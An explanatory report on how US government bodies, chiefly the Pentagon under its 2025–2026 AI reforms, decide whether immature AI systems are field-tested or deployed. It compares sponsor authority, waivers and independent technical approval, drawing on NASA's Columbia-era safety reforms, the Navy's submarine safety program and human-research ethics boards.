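# Who decides whether an unfinished AI system is field-tested or deployed in a government-sponsored project

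## What is being decided, and who takes part

When a government pays a company or laboratory to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system, several parties share the decision about whether it is ready for people to use. One body funds the project, an official runs it, a developer builds the system, and other offices test it, check its security and formally accept its risks. These parties tend to disagree most about immature systems, meaning those that nobody has yet shown to work reliably in the conditions where people will use them. Most of the documented AI disputes are American and military, so much of the vocabulary comes from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since 2025).

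In a hypothetical dispute, a company has built a model that finds vehicles in drone images. It finds 92% of vehicles in the laboratory but 70% in rain. A commander whose headquarters pays for the project wants the model next month.

The share of vehicles the model finds overall depends on how often it rains. If rain falls on a quarter of the flights, it will find about 86 or 87 vehicles in 100, but in a wet month it will miss closer to 30 than 8. These detection rates don't measure how often the model marks a barn as a truck. Nobody in the example has measured how many vehicles analysts find by eye in the same weather, so the model's 70 may be better or worse than their result.

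### The parties

The commander is the sponsor, the government body or official that pays for a project and wants its result. Sponsors know the mission and how a late delivery would hurt them, but they usually know much less about why a model fails. Their superiors may also judge them on speed. In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026) set up seven flagship projects, each under a program leader paired with a sponsoring organization. It required monthly progress reports, a first demonstration with users within six months, and statistics on how fast each project deploys.

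The program manager runs the project day to day and is accountable for its cost, schedule and performance. Machine learning, in which a model learns a procedure from examples, makes the schedule hard to promise. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that teams typically train several models in succession before they get a satisfactory one. A conventional plan doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the team knows every task in advance and does each one once. If the vehicle model needs retraining on wet-weather images, the program manager can only guess how long that will take.

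The company developing the system knows most about the training data and what the training rewarded. It wants to satisfy its contract, which can reward the wrong behavior. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector. If the company is paid only for catching attacks, training will increase false alarms, possibly until the device is unusable. Government testers may be unable to check for such problems, because the standard contract wording on "data" may not cover the data used to train the model.

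Scientists and engineers work for the developer or for a government laboratory. They have seen which experiments failed and know which claims rest on weak evidence, although even they often don't understand well how a model works internally. They want their results to prove correct, but raising an objection can damage their standing with an employer that needs the sale.

Developmental testers work alongside the project while the system is being built. Operational testers come later and assess, independently of the developer, whether the system works for its real users in realistic conditions. Both groups produce evidence for a decision that someone else makes, and the Department of Defense treats accountability for how a system is used as outside the testers' job. Missing a fault can hurt a tester professionally, while a delay mostly hurts the sponsor and the users.

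The end users in the example are the analysts who would read the model's output and the troops who would act on it. They know how bad weather and a heavy workload affect a tool, and they are the first to face the consequences when it fails. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that users, as much as developers and testers, define how much testing is enough. Users will compare the system with whatever they had before.

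### Five decisions that people run together

"Next month" could refer to any of five decisions: whether to run a laboratory trial, run a field test, deploy the model in a limited way, deploy it fully, or replace a model already in use. In a laboratory trial, the company runs the model on stored images, so a missed truck harms nobody. In a field test, real users try the model in realistic or real conditions before any decision to deploy it. Deployment, which military sources call fielding, means regular use. A limited deployment might cover one unit in dry weather. The decision to replace a model often gets the least attention.

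Field tests reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Dogfighting software from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had beaten a human pilot in simulation. When the software was tested in a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off, the same novel maneuvers that had excited people in simulation made the pilots end the test.

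The system can be introduced more cautiously. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) recommend "shadow" tests, in which a model processes live data but nobody acts on its output, and "canary" tests, in which a small share of users get the model first. The commander could run a shadow test next month, with analysts still searching every image themselves, to learn how local rain affects the model's performance.

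For large programs, the Pentagon ties the later steps to formal reviews. Passing one of them, Milestone C, allows a first small production run or, for an information system, a limited deployment. Another review, of operational test results, comes before full production. Software projects and urgent purchases follow other routes, some of which lead directly to use in the field. The January 2026 memorandum loosens the sequence further by calling for continuous field experiments in which operators get new capabilities, give feedback within days and receive updates quickly. That approach may make it hard to tell when a field test has become a deployment.

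### How officials judge maturity

A system's maturity is usually measured by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA introduced for space technology. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and lists the evidence needed to leave it. Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning, with a level 0 for pure theory and a review at every step. Only research staff conduct the first reviews, and other specialists join later. A system's overall level is that of its least mature part. The upper levels of the two scales compare roughly as follows.

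| Level | NASA's scale, for software | Machine-learning scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Key components work together in the laboratory | The model works on real, representative data |
| 5 | The whole software chain passes tests in a relevant environment | Researchers hand the model to a mixed product team |
| 6 | A prototype handles realistic, full-scale problems | Engineers bring the code up to product standard |
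| 7 | A prototype with all key functions runs in the operational environment | The team integrates the model into existing systems |
| 8 | The finished system passes test and demonstration | Representatives of all interested parties review it; go or no-go |
| 9 | The system has worked in real missions | The model is in use, under continuous monitoring |

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For instance, a target recognizer that excels in clear weather may fail in fog. The paper proposes adding five criteria, which are alignment with the commander's intent, confidence justified by test evidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Human readiness covers whether users know the tool's limits, since people can trust a machine too much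 or too little. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on automating such ratings, briefly surveys scales that others have built for hospitals, public agencies and companies.

None of this settles who decides. A commander can learn from a readiness level that the vehicle model is a prototype with a known weakness in rain. But whether a 30 percent miss rate is tolerable depends on how people will use the output. Browne and Bailey treat that as a judgment for decision-makers, because an error rate that is acceptable in a recommendation may be unacceptable in a weapon.

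### Why AI strains the sequence of test and then deploy

Testing before use suits aircraft because engineers know from physics where behavior changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. They test there, and elsewhere they can estimate behavior between tested points. The Department of Defense cautions its testers against estimating this way with machine learning. A small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, failures can be scattered among ordinary conditions, and in most cases no theory predicts where. In the invented case, the weakness in rain was found because somebody tested in rain. Wet snow or a new camouflage net might cause equally bad performance, and testers could not tell that from the rain results. Conditions also change after the test, and performance can drift from what the testers measured.

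General-purpose models pose a different problem for testers. The vehicle model has one task to check, but large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. According to the guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers. Testers have to work out which tasks a model does reliably, and users may start using it for other tasks in the meantime.

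Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled that older military software was upgraded every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of testing. AI updates may come within hours or days, he said, especially in a war, when an outdated model could be worse than none. He suggested that units might need their own qualified testers. In the same talk, he warned that racing China to put systems in the field would expose faults on the battlefield.

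The Department of War wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, but Lavin and colleagues would send any change to a deployed model back to level 7 or earlier. A team could perhaps do both if it automated most of the tests, and Lavin and colleagues propose a fixed "golden dataset" for comparing each version with the last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, likewise orders both rapid adoption of the newest models and rigorous testing. An approval signed in March may refer to a model that is no longer in use by June, and someone must decide whether it covers the new one.

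### The kinds of power

The powers of those who take part in these decisions range from a right to speak to a right to set the rules aside. The weakest is the right to be heard, which leaves the decision-maker free to disregard what was said. Formal advice is recorded, so there is evidence of any override, meaning a decision to proceed despite a recorded safety objection. Most test reports count as formal advice.

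Concurrence is formal agreement that a decision needs before it can go ahead. For example, a safety evaluator must issue a document called a safety release before service members take part in an operational test. An official who fails to get concurrence can often take the matter to a common superior. A veto is stronger because the refusal stands whatever the other participants want. Some holders can also use it after deployment.

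Someone who holds a waiver power can give permission to skip a requirement, which may remove the step at which somebody else would have advised or refused. The January 2026 memorandum created the "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, objects that this makes oversight a negotiable exception. The board cannot waive steps that Congress requires, such as independent technical risk assessments.

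Civilian agencies have similar powers. At the Department of Homeland Security, the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive the law or government-wide policy. The officer can also order an end to any use that breaks the directive.

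### Signing for the risk

Testing never removes all risk, so an official has to accept what remains. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to proceed despite a known remaining risk. In many approval systems, a greater risk requires a more senior official's signature.

The most common form of this decision in the US government is the authorization to operate, the signed permission to run software on a government network. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards behind it. NIST's *authorization to operate* glossary entry defines it as a senior official's decision to authorize the system and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. The official must sign before operations begin, according to the rule reproduced on CSF Tools' *CA-6* page. The official works from a file containing the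 security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a schedule of remaining fixes. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the purpose is to ensure accountability by requiring one senior person to judge whether the risk is acceptable. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, that person is the chief information officer.

The authorization concerns security and privacy, so an official could properly authorize the vehicle model, with its figure of 70 in 100, provided the software is secure, and could refuse a far better model that leaks data. An office can save time by accepting an authorization that another office has already granted. This practice is called reciprocity, and the Department of War wants to speed it up.

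### Who could stop the vehicle model

Suppose the model only marks images for analysts. The people who could stop or delay it hold very unequal powers.

| Party | What it could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commander (sponsor) | Withdraw the request or the money | Wants the model next month |
| Program manager | Hold back delivery, or restrict use to dry weather | Answers to superiors who track speed |
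| Developer | Decline to deliver, if the contract allows it | Has little say after delivery |
| Scientists | Be heard | Nobody needs their signature |
| Testers | Give formal advice: report the result in rain | Somebody else decides |
| Safety evaluator | Withhold concurrence for a test with troops | Must find a danger to people |
| Authorizing official | Veto use on the network | Judges security and privacy |
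| Analysts (end users) | Be heard; ignore the output | Depends on their orders and workload |

The developer's position is weak after delivery because the White House has told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter a system they depend on without government approval. The Pentagon's independent test office might add its own report on the model. But only the commander and the program manager clearly have the power to block the model over the fact in dispute, which is that it finds only 70 of every 100 vehicles when it rains. The safety evaluator could act on that fact if a missed vehicle would endanger the troops in the test.

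If the same model selected targets for an autonomous weapon, more people would have to agree. According to the 2025 guidebook, the Pentagon's directive on such weapons has senior officials review the plans before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then review the system again before fielding. In June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days.

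## The sponsor should decide and may accept the risk of an unfinished system

In the vehicle example, only the commander and the program manager could clearly block the model over its poor results in rain. The current US administration would consider that roughly right. The commander has to carry out the mission and answer for the outcome with or without the model. On this view, testers and engineers should inform the decision but not make it, and the sponsor may knowingly accept a system that they consider unfinished.

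The administration has made this view policy in three steps. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a reform of weapons buying in November 2025 and signed the AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026.

### Responsibility and the cost of delay

One argument for letting the sponsor decide is democratic. Voters elect a president, who appoints civilian leaders, who direct commanders. In Memorandum 11, the White House traces public trust in the military to this "unbroken chain of command and accountability". A company engineer who could refuse a system would have power over a mission without answering to any voter. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected to letting a company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions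 could threaten military missions, US official says*. The argument is weaker against government testers, because a tester who applies a requirement that Congress wrote is also carrying out a decision made by elected officials.

Another argument is that delay leads to deaths. In a speech transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something late, overpriced or faulty. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die, for instance because they lack equipment they need. Hegseth said that an "85% solution" today was far better than a perfect one that never leaves testing. One of his examples was the MRAP, a truck built to survive roadside bombs. As defense secretary, Robert Gates got it to the troops quickly by going around the normal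 process.

The vehicle model finds 86 or 87 of every 100 vehicles overall, which makes it close to an 85 percent solution. The case for fielding it quickly depends on how many vehicles analysts already find by eye. Suppose the drones pass over 1,000 vehicles a month. If analysts find 800 of them, relying on the model instead would find about 65 more each month, so a six-month delay for further tests would mean about 390 more missed vehicles. But if analysts already find 900, relying on the model would miss about 35 more each month than they do.

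The comparison with trucks is also imperfect. A crew can plan around a feature that its truck always lacks, but the model's misses cluster in the rain, and perhaps in other conditions that nobody has tried.

Supporters of early deployment answer that people find those conditions by using the system in the field. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asks for rapid iteration in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". The Pentagon's joint command-and-control program, which helps headquarters combine and act on data from across the military, offers some support. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) write that the software's intended users worked directly with technologists and senior leaders. The program had a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb used to head the office that led the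 program, so this isn't a neutral account. They also call fast adoption versus responsible use a false choice, and they credit the Pentagon's human oversight with guarding against catastrophic risks. Their example is better evidence for involving users early than for skipping checks.

### What operators can judge

A version of this view gives most weight to the people who will use the system. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official who now works at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes this position in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025). Plummer argues that engineers and program managers would define "trustworthy" AI by technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering and success in laboratory tests. The likely result would be systems that are secure but brittle, or that never fully reach the field. Lawyers and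 compliance officers would want explanations and human control, which Plummer thinks would do more to ensure that someone can be blamed than to win wars.

Operators would ask whether they could rely on the system in combat. Plummer turns this into questions that a tester could try to answer, such as whether the system works when communications are poor, whether it reduces or adds to its user's mental load, whether a unit can connect it to its other systems without engineering expertise, and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically. Past equipment has had such problems, including radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

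Plummer wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or use, and to have it weighed alongside cybersecurity and operational tests. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would settle conflicts between definitions and could hold back a program that operators don't trust. Units would get money and freedom to try systems for themselves. These proposals would limit the sponsor as well as the engineers. If the analysts had no confidence in the vehicle model, their assessment could delay it no matter how much the commander wanted it.

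Operators can't see every kind of failure, though. An analyst will notice that a tool is slow or confusing, but if the model leaves a truck unmarked, the analyst won't know unless somebody also searches the image by eye. Operators can also become too deferential when recommendations are well written and include precise coordinates, as War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) warns. Operators' confidence in a system is therefore good evidence of whether they will use it, but weaker evidence of how often it is wrong.

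### The acquisition reform of November 2025

In the November speech, Hegseth mainly complained that nobody was in charge. Approving requirements, which set out what a new system must do, often took more than 300 days for a single document and involved dozens of reviewers. Hegseth cancelled the approval process and said work that had taken three to eight years could take one.

The reform puts groups of related programs under "portfolio acquisition executives". Each executive is the one official accountable for a portfolio's results, and the program managers report directly to them. These executives can trade performance against cost and schedule, shift money between programs within set limits, and seek waivers. They are to stay in their posts longer than their predecessors did, so they are still there when the results come in. The main measure on their scorecards is the time it takes to get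 weapons to the troops. Hastings (2026), in a briefing for industry, quotes the reform's central memorandum: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle".

In the speech, Hegseth called early and frequent testing essential at certain stages but criticized "testing for the sake of testing". The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises better test ranges, more people who run tests, and fewer who supervise them. It also calls for more use of simulation and for rigorous assessments of whether a technology is mature.

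The larger change is in who can insist on the findings. Some engineering experts hold technical authority, meaning that a program needs their agreement on safety matters although they work outside its chain of command. The strategy would have technical experts "supervised and rated by the program leaders they support". The stated reasons are that some parts of the military had slipped into working through checklists, and that too many of these experts, some without enough expertise, had caused delays and raised costs. The arrangement may well produce quicker answers, but an expert who objects to a deployment would be objecting to the person who writes their performance review, whose own scorecard measures speed.

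Some outside specialists support taking more risk in defense acquisitions. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn argue that falling behind is now a greater danger than overspending, and that the old system often delivered error-prone equipment anyway. But they warn that acquisition reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new equipment works.

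### The AI strategy memorandum of January 2026

Two months later Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI. His memorandum states that the Department of War must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word or estimate either risk, so the sentence works as a general presumption in favor of speed. That presumption seems reasonable for a tool that drafts routine contracts, because a person can read and fix the draft. It is much harder to defend for a system that proposes targets, and Hegseth doesn't distinguish between the two. He also told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war".

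The Department of War can act on this presumption through the Barrier Removal Board, which belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can send obstacles it can't remove to the deputy secretary. In the department's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes barriers in testing, network authorization, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks".

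If the Pentagon's own instructions required the company to test the vehicle model in bad weather, the board could waive the test. If Congress had written the requirement into law, the board could not waive it, and the commander would have to use an exception in the law or get Congress to change it. Congress has been adding such legal requirements. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Many speed up adoption, but others require the department to develop standards and frameworks for governing its use of AI.

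Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for waivers, meaning protections that make up for a skipped step. If the board waived the bad-weather test, for example, it could allow the model to be used only on dry days, or have analysts keep checking a sample of images by eye. The memorandum doesn't forbid such conditions, but the board doesn't have to impose them. Hegseth also doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require the board to publish them. The White House set stricter rules for a different kind of waiver in Memorandum 11, which lets an agency keep working with a vendor it would otherwise have to drop, but only for up to a year and only if it reports the exception in writing.

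Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office, the department's central AI office, to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that lets the department meet its 30-day target for deploying new models. The ability to meet this target becomes a "primary procurement criterion" when the department buys models. Read literally, this governs which vendors the department chooses and doesn't order every unit to switch to every new model. In practice, testers have about a month unless the vendor gives them access before release. Hegseth left it to others to work out how to evaluate a model in that time.

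Each flagship project has a single accountable leader, and the central AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. The office also measures how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and these figures will largely determine which projects keep their funding. That gives operators some influence, since a tool they ignore should lose funding. But heavy use doesn't prove that a tool is good, particularly if commanders order people to use it.

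One official holds much of this authority. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that Hegseth also made the under secretary for research and engineering the department's "single CTO", or chief technology officer, with decision authority and accountability for outcomes. The central AI office had moved into the under secretary's organization in August 2025. So the official who receives the monthly progress reports and answers for the results also runs the board that can waive the tests. Supporters would call that clear responsibility, but it also means that the person deciding on a waiver has a strong interest in granting it.

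### Adoption and assurance in Memorandum 11

Memorandum 11 extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The 30-day figure doesn't appear in the published text.

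Under the same memorandum's duty of assurance, agencies must make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one keeps working under varied conditions, including some outside its intended use. The vehicle model might be reliable in dry weather but not robust. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. The memorandum gives no thresholds for these, so it doesn't establish whether finding 70 vehicles in 100 is enough.

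President Trump placed this duty on "the national security enterprise", which covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and others. Specific officials are responsible for some of the work. The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency had 120 days, until early October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, including baseline security practices, and to submit standard testing and evaluation methods to White House officials for review.

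Nobody has the job of certifying that a particular system meets the standard, or of stopping one that doesn't. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, censorship and unlawful surveillance, and doesn't mention whether the technology works. Without a named certifier, the decision presumably falls to whoever already has the authority to deploy the system, which fits the view that the sponsor should decide. But an agency could then meet the memorandum's adoption requirements on a visible schedule while its assurance work fell behind, and no particular official would have to answer for the gap.

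### Power to waive and capacity to judge

The main objection is that the power to waive checks now exceeds the department's ability to judge what it is waiving. War on the Rocks makes this objection, though it agrees that many of the old barriers deserved to go. A waiver removes a delay, but it doesn't supply the information the skipped test would have produced. The board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem" if there are too few people to evaluate a model.

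Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to comply. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The department's Responsible AI staff began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost people to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Meanwhile, the number of companies authorized to supply advanced models for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. The department relies heavily on the vendors' own benchmarks to judge these models.

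Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery and proposing targets, resembles the vehicle example. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the same Army corps. It may have improved a great deal since then, but nobody outside the program can tell. A sponsor would need an up-to-date comparison with human analysts to weigh the benefits of speed against the harm from errors.

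The department's acquisition strategy partly addresses staffing. Officials argue that the cuts return the central test office to the role Congress gave it and move most oversight to the military services, closer to the work. This could be an improvement if the services have people who can evaluate general-purpose models. War on the Rocks doubts that any part of the Pentagon has enough such people.

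Defenders of the sponsor's authority also argue more broadly that the old process wasn't providing much assurance either. Plummer describes its typical products as "exquisite but unused systems" that took years and billions of dollars and had little effect on operations. AI makes this worse because a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, while some models change every few weeks. Troops who go without a tool during that time bear a risk that test reports don't record.

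This reply is persuasive against long reviews that examine an outdated version or produce nothing a commander can use, but less so against a short test of the current version. In the vehicle example, a few more flights in the rain, comparing the model with analysts searching by eye, would show whether the model was an improvement. The commander could then accept the risk with some idea of its size. Somebody has to be available to run the test, though, and the board can't provide that person by waiving a rule. Memorandum 11 calls for an AI test range and a reserve of outside experts, but both depend on money from Congress, like the rest of the order.

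## An independent technical body should have to agree first

With a few more flights in the rain, the commander could learn how the vehicle model compares with analysts searching by eye. But the commander could still deploy the model after a bad result, because the testers in the example only give advice. Accident investigators, safety engineers and some members of Congress consider advice too weak a safeguard for systems that can get people killed. They want an expert outside the project to have to agree first, so that the project can't proceed over an objection.

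A late delivery shows up on a program manager's record within weeks, but a risk that the manager accepts may take years to cause an accident, or may never cause one. Even an honest manager with a deadline will therefore tend to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. If so, the person responsible for the schedule shouldn't also decide whether the system is safe enough. That decision should require the agreement of someone whose pay, budget and promotion don't depend on the program. The Department of War's acquisition strategy would instead have program leaders supervise and rate the technical experts who support them.

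### The Columbia investigation

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The shuttle program's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

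NASA had tried to make its safety staff independent before, but each time the programs kept control of the money. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding stayed tied to the programs they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers overruled engineers' objections to the launch, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to judge. It suggested central funding, which NASA had not adopted by the time it lost Columbia.

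In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight, though it didn't think the proposal was a perfect solution.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and every waiver of them, as Warwick reported for the aviation publisher FlightGlobal. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. A margin is the gap between what a part has to withstand and what it can withstand, and managers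 who are behind schedule can be tempted to use it up. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board is nearly the opposite, because the official who runs it is also responsible for getting AI delivered.

### How NASA accepts a remaining risk

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Their part in accepting risk is easiest to see in a directive numbered 8700.1E, issued by NASA (2008) and no longer in force. It concerned residual risk, meaning whatever danger remains after engineers have done all they can to reduce it. Any technical decision that left such a risk needed four agreements:

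1. The technical authority for that field assessed the risk independently and judged the technical merits of the case. If the decision affected a requirement that the authority owned, the authority had to approve it. Otherwise the authority had to concur.
2. A safety official separately decided whether the risk was low enough for anyone to accept.
3. If the risk was to human safety, the people who would face it volunteered to take it, and someone in their supervisory chain also consented.
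4. The program, project or facility manager formally accepted the risk.

The supervisor's consent was meant to protect people who might be reluctant to refuse. An astronaut who wants to fly again may not feel free to turn down a dangerous flight, so the director of the center that employed the crew also had to consent. NASA's administrator consented on behalf of the general public.

The manager came last on the list and could decline a risk that everyone else had approved, but couldn't accept one alone. The technical authority's concurrence was required, but it didn't have a veto, because NASA's formal dissent process could take a disagreement up to the administrator.

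NASA (2022) replaced the older directive with 8700.1F on July 28, 2022, and the new one is in force until July 28, 2027. It no longer lists the four agreements. Instead, the heads of NASA's mission directorates, which oversee groups of programs, define in advance how much risk is acceptable for each mission. The administrator approves the acceptable level of risk to astronauts. Program managers then have to show, with explicit assumptions and objective evidence, that their programs are within these limits.

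| | 8700.1E (2008) | 8700.1F (2022, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Approves or concurs with accepting the risk | Concurs or doesn't, with both the risk decision and the adequacy of the safety case |
| What the authority checks | Technical merit and the size of the risk | The technical basis, and whether the decision-maker is senior enough to accept this much risk |
| People exposed | Volunteer individually, and a supervisor also consents | An authorized official consents for them, unless following accepted standards already establishes consent |
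| Right to stop work | Employees may stop work they believe unsafe and ask for an analysis | Employees may refuse work with a risk of death or serious injury that they find unacceptable |
| Final acceptance | The program, project or facility manager | The mission directorate head accepts the overall case |

Setting the acceptable risk early helps because officials choose the limit before a deadline gives them a reason to raise it. But the newer directive protects the individual less, replacing consent with a right of refusal. It also doesn't specify what happens if a technical authority declines to concur.

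Under a Pentagon version of the older procedure, the commander in the vehicle example could no longer decide with the program manager alone. An engineer outside the commander's headquarters would also have to accept the evidence behind the model's figure of 70 in 100. The consent requirement would be harder to apply. Soldiers act under orders, so asking them to volunteer for a risk may not mean much, and civilians near a target can't consent at all. Somebody would have to speak for both groups, as NASA's administrator did for the public.

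### Submarines

About six weeks before Columbia was lost, a NASA team finished a report on a working example of divided authority, the Navy's submarine safety program. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (December 2002), the product of a joint comparison with the Navy, identified the program's main features, including very few waivers and a compliance check independent of program management.

The program, called SUBSAFE, followed the loss of the submarine Thresher and the 129 people aboard in April 1963. Sullivan told a congressional committee (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003) that shortly before the loss, inspectors had tested 145 of the ship's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints on the whole ship. The Navy believes that at least one bad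 joint failed and flooded the engine room.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three organizationally independent offices. The program manager handles cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the standards, and only it can approve departures from them. A safety and quality office audits the work. Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, calls this a "separation of powers" and cites cost and schedule pressure as one reason the Navy spends so much on checking.

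Before a new submarine goes to sea for trials, the program manager collects the required records, and the technical authority and the safety office review and approve them. The program manager then takes the file to a more senior certifying official, who confirms that everyone has concurred and that they have discussed any dissent. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions. The records must include signed evidence of the work itself, such as weld forms and pressure tests, and the Navy won't certify the submarine without it, however well the shipyard did the job.

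Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. This is strong evidence for the program as a whole, even though it comes from an admiral whose own office set the technical requirements. It is weaker evidence for the division of authority, because the program also brought stricter design rules, better records and regular audits.

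The full three-way split also came late, in September 1985, when the Navy set up the safety and quality office as an independent organization. The program was by then more than 20 years old, so more than half of those 40 years came before the split. But the new office did help to expose a decline in standards. Its audits turned up discrepancies, and a senior review group then joined the investigation. Together they found complacency, which they blamed on past success, and staff who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals.

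SUBSAFE is also narrow, covering only whether the submarine stays watertight and can get back to the surface. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE reviewers don't have to decide whether the submarine is worth having. An AI version could let an outside expert veto a system over a short list of dangerous failures, such as marking a friendly vehicle as an enemy, but only advise on everything else.

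The evidence would be harder to reproduce for AI, because nobody can sign for an individual weight in a neural network the way an inspector can test a weld and sign for it. The closest substitutes are records of the training data and test results for the exact version in use. The Navy also recertifies the affected systems whenever somebody works on them. If the Pentagon did the same with AI while replacing models within 30 days of each release, reviewers would be recertifying systems almost constantly.

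### Medical and other research on people

Research on human subjects follows a stricter rule. The Common Rule, a US regulation that the Pentagon and many civilian agencies have adopted, requires an ethics board called an institutional review board to approve a study before it starts. At least one member must come from outside the institution. Officials of the university or hospital may stop a study that the board approved, for lack of money or any other good reason, but they may not approve one that the board rejected.

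The sponsor would keep every power except the power to field-test or deploy a system after the technical body has refused. In the vehicle example, the commander could cancel or postpone the model, but couldn't deploy it after a refusal. Unlike at NASA, no superior within the institution could overrule the refusal. The researchers would have to change the study and resubmit it.

Such a hard stop is easier to justify for research than for war. Patients in a delayed study usually get the treatment they would have had anyway, while delaying a weapon or warning system may leave troops exposed to attack in the meantime. The Common Rule excludes authorized operational activities in support of defense and national security, so it is mostly a model for overseeing military deployments rather than a rule that already governs them.

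### What the Pentagon's test office can block

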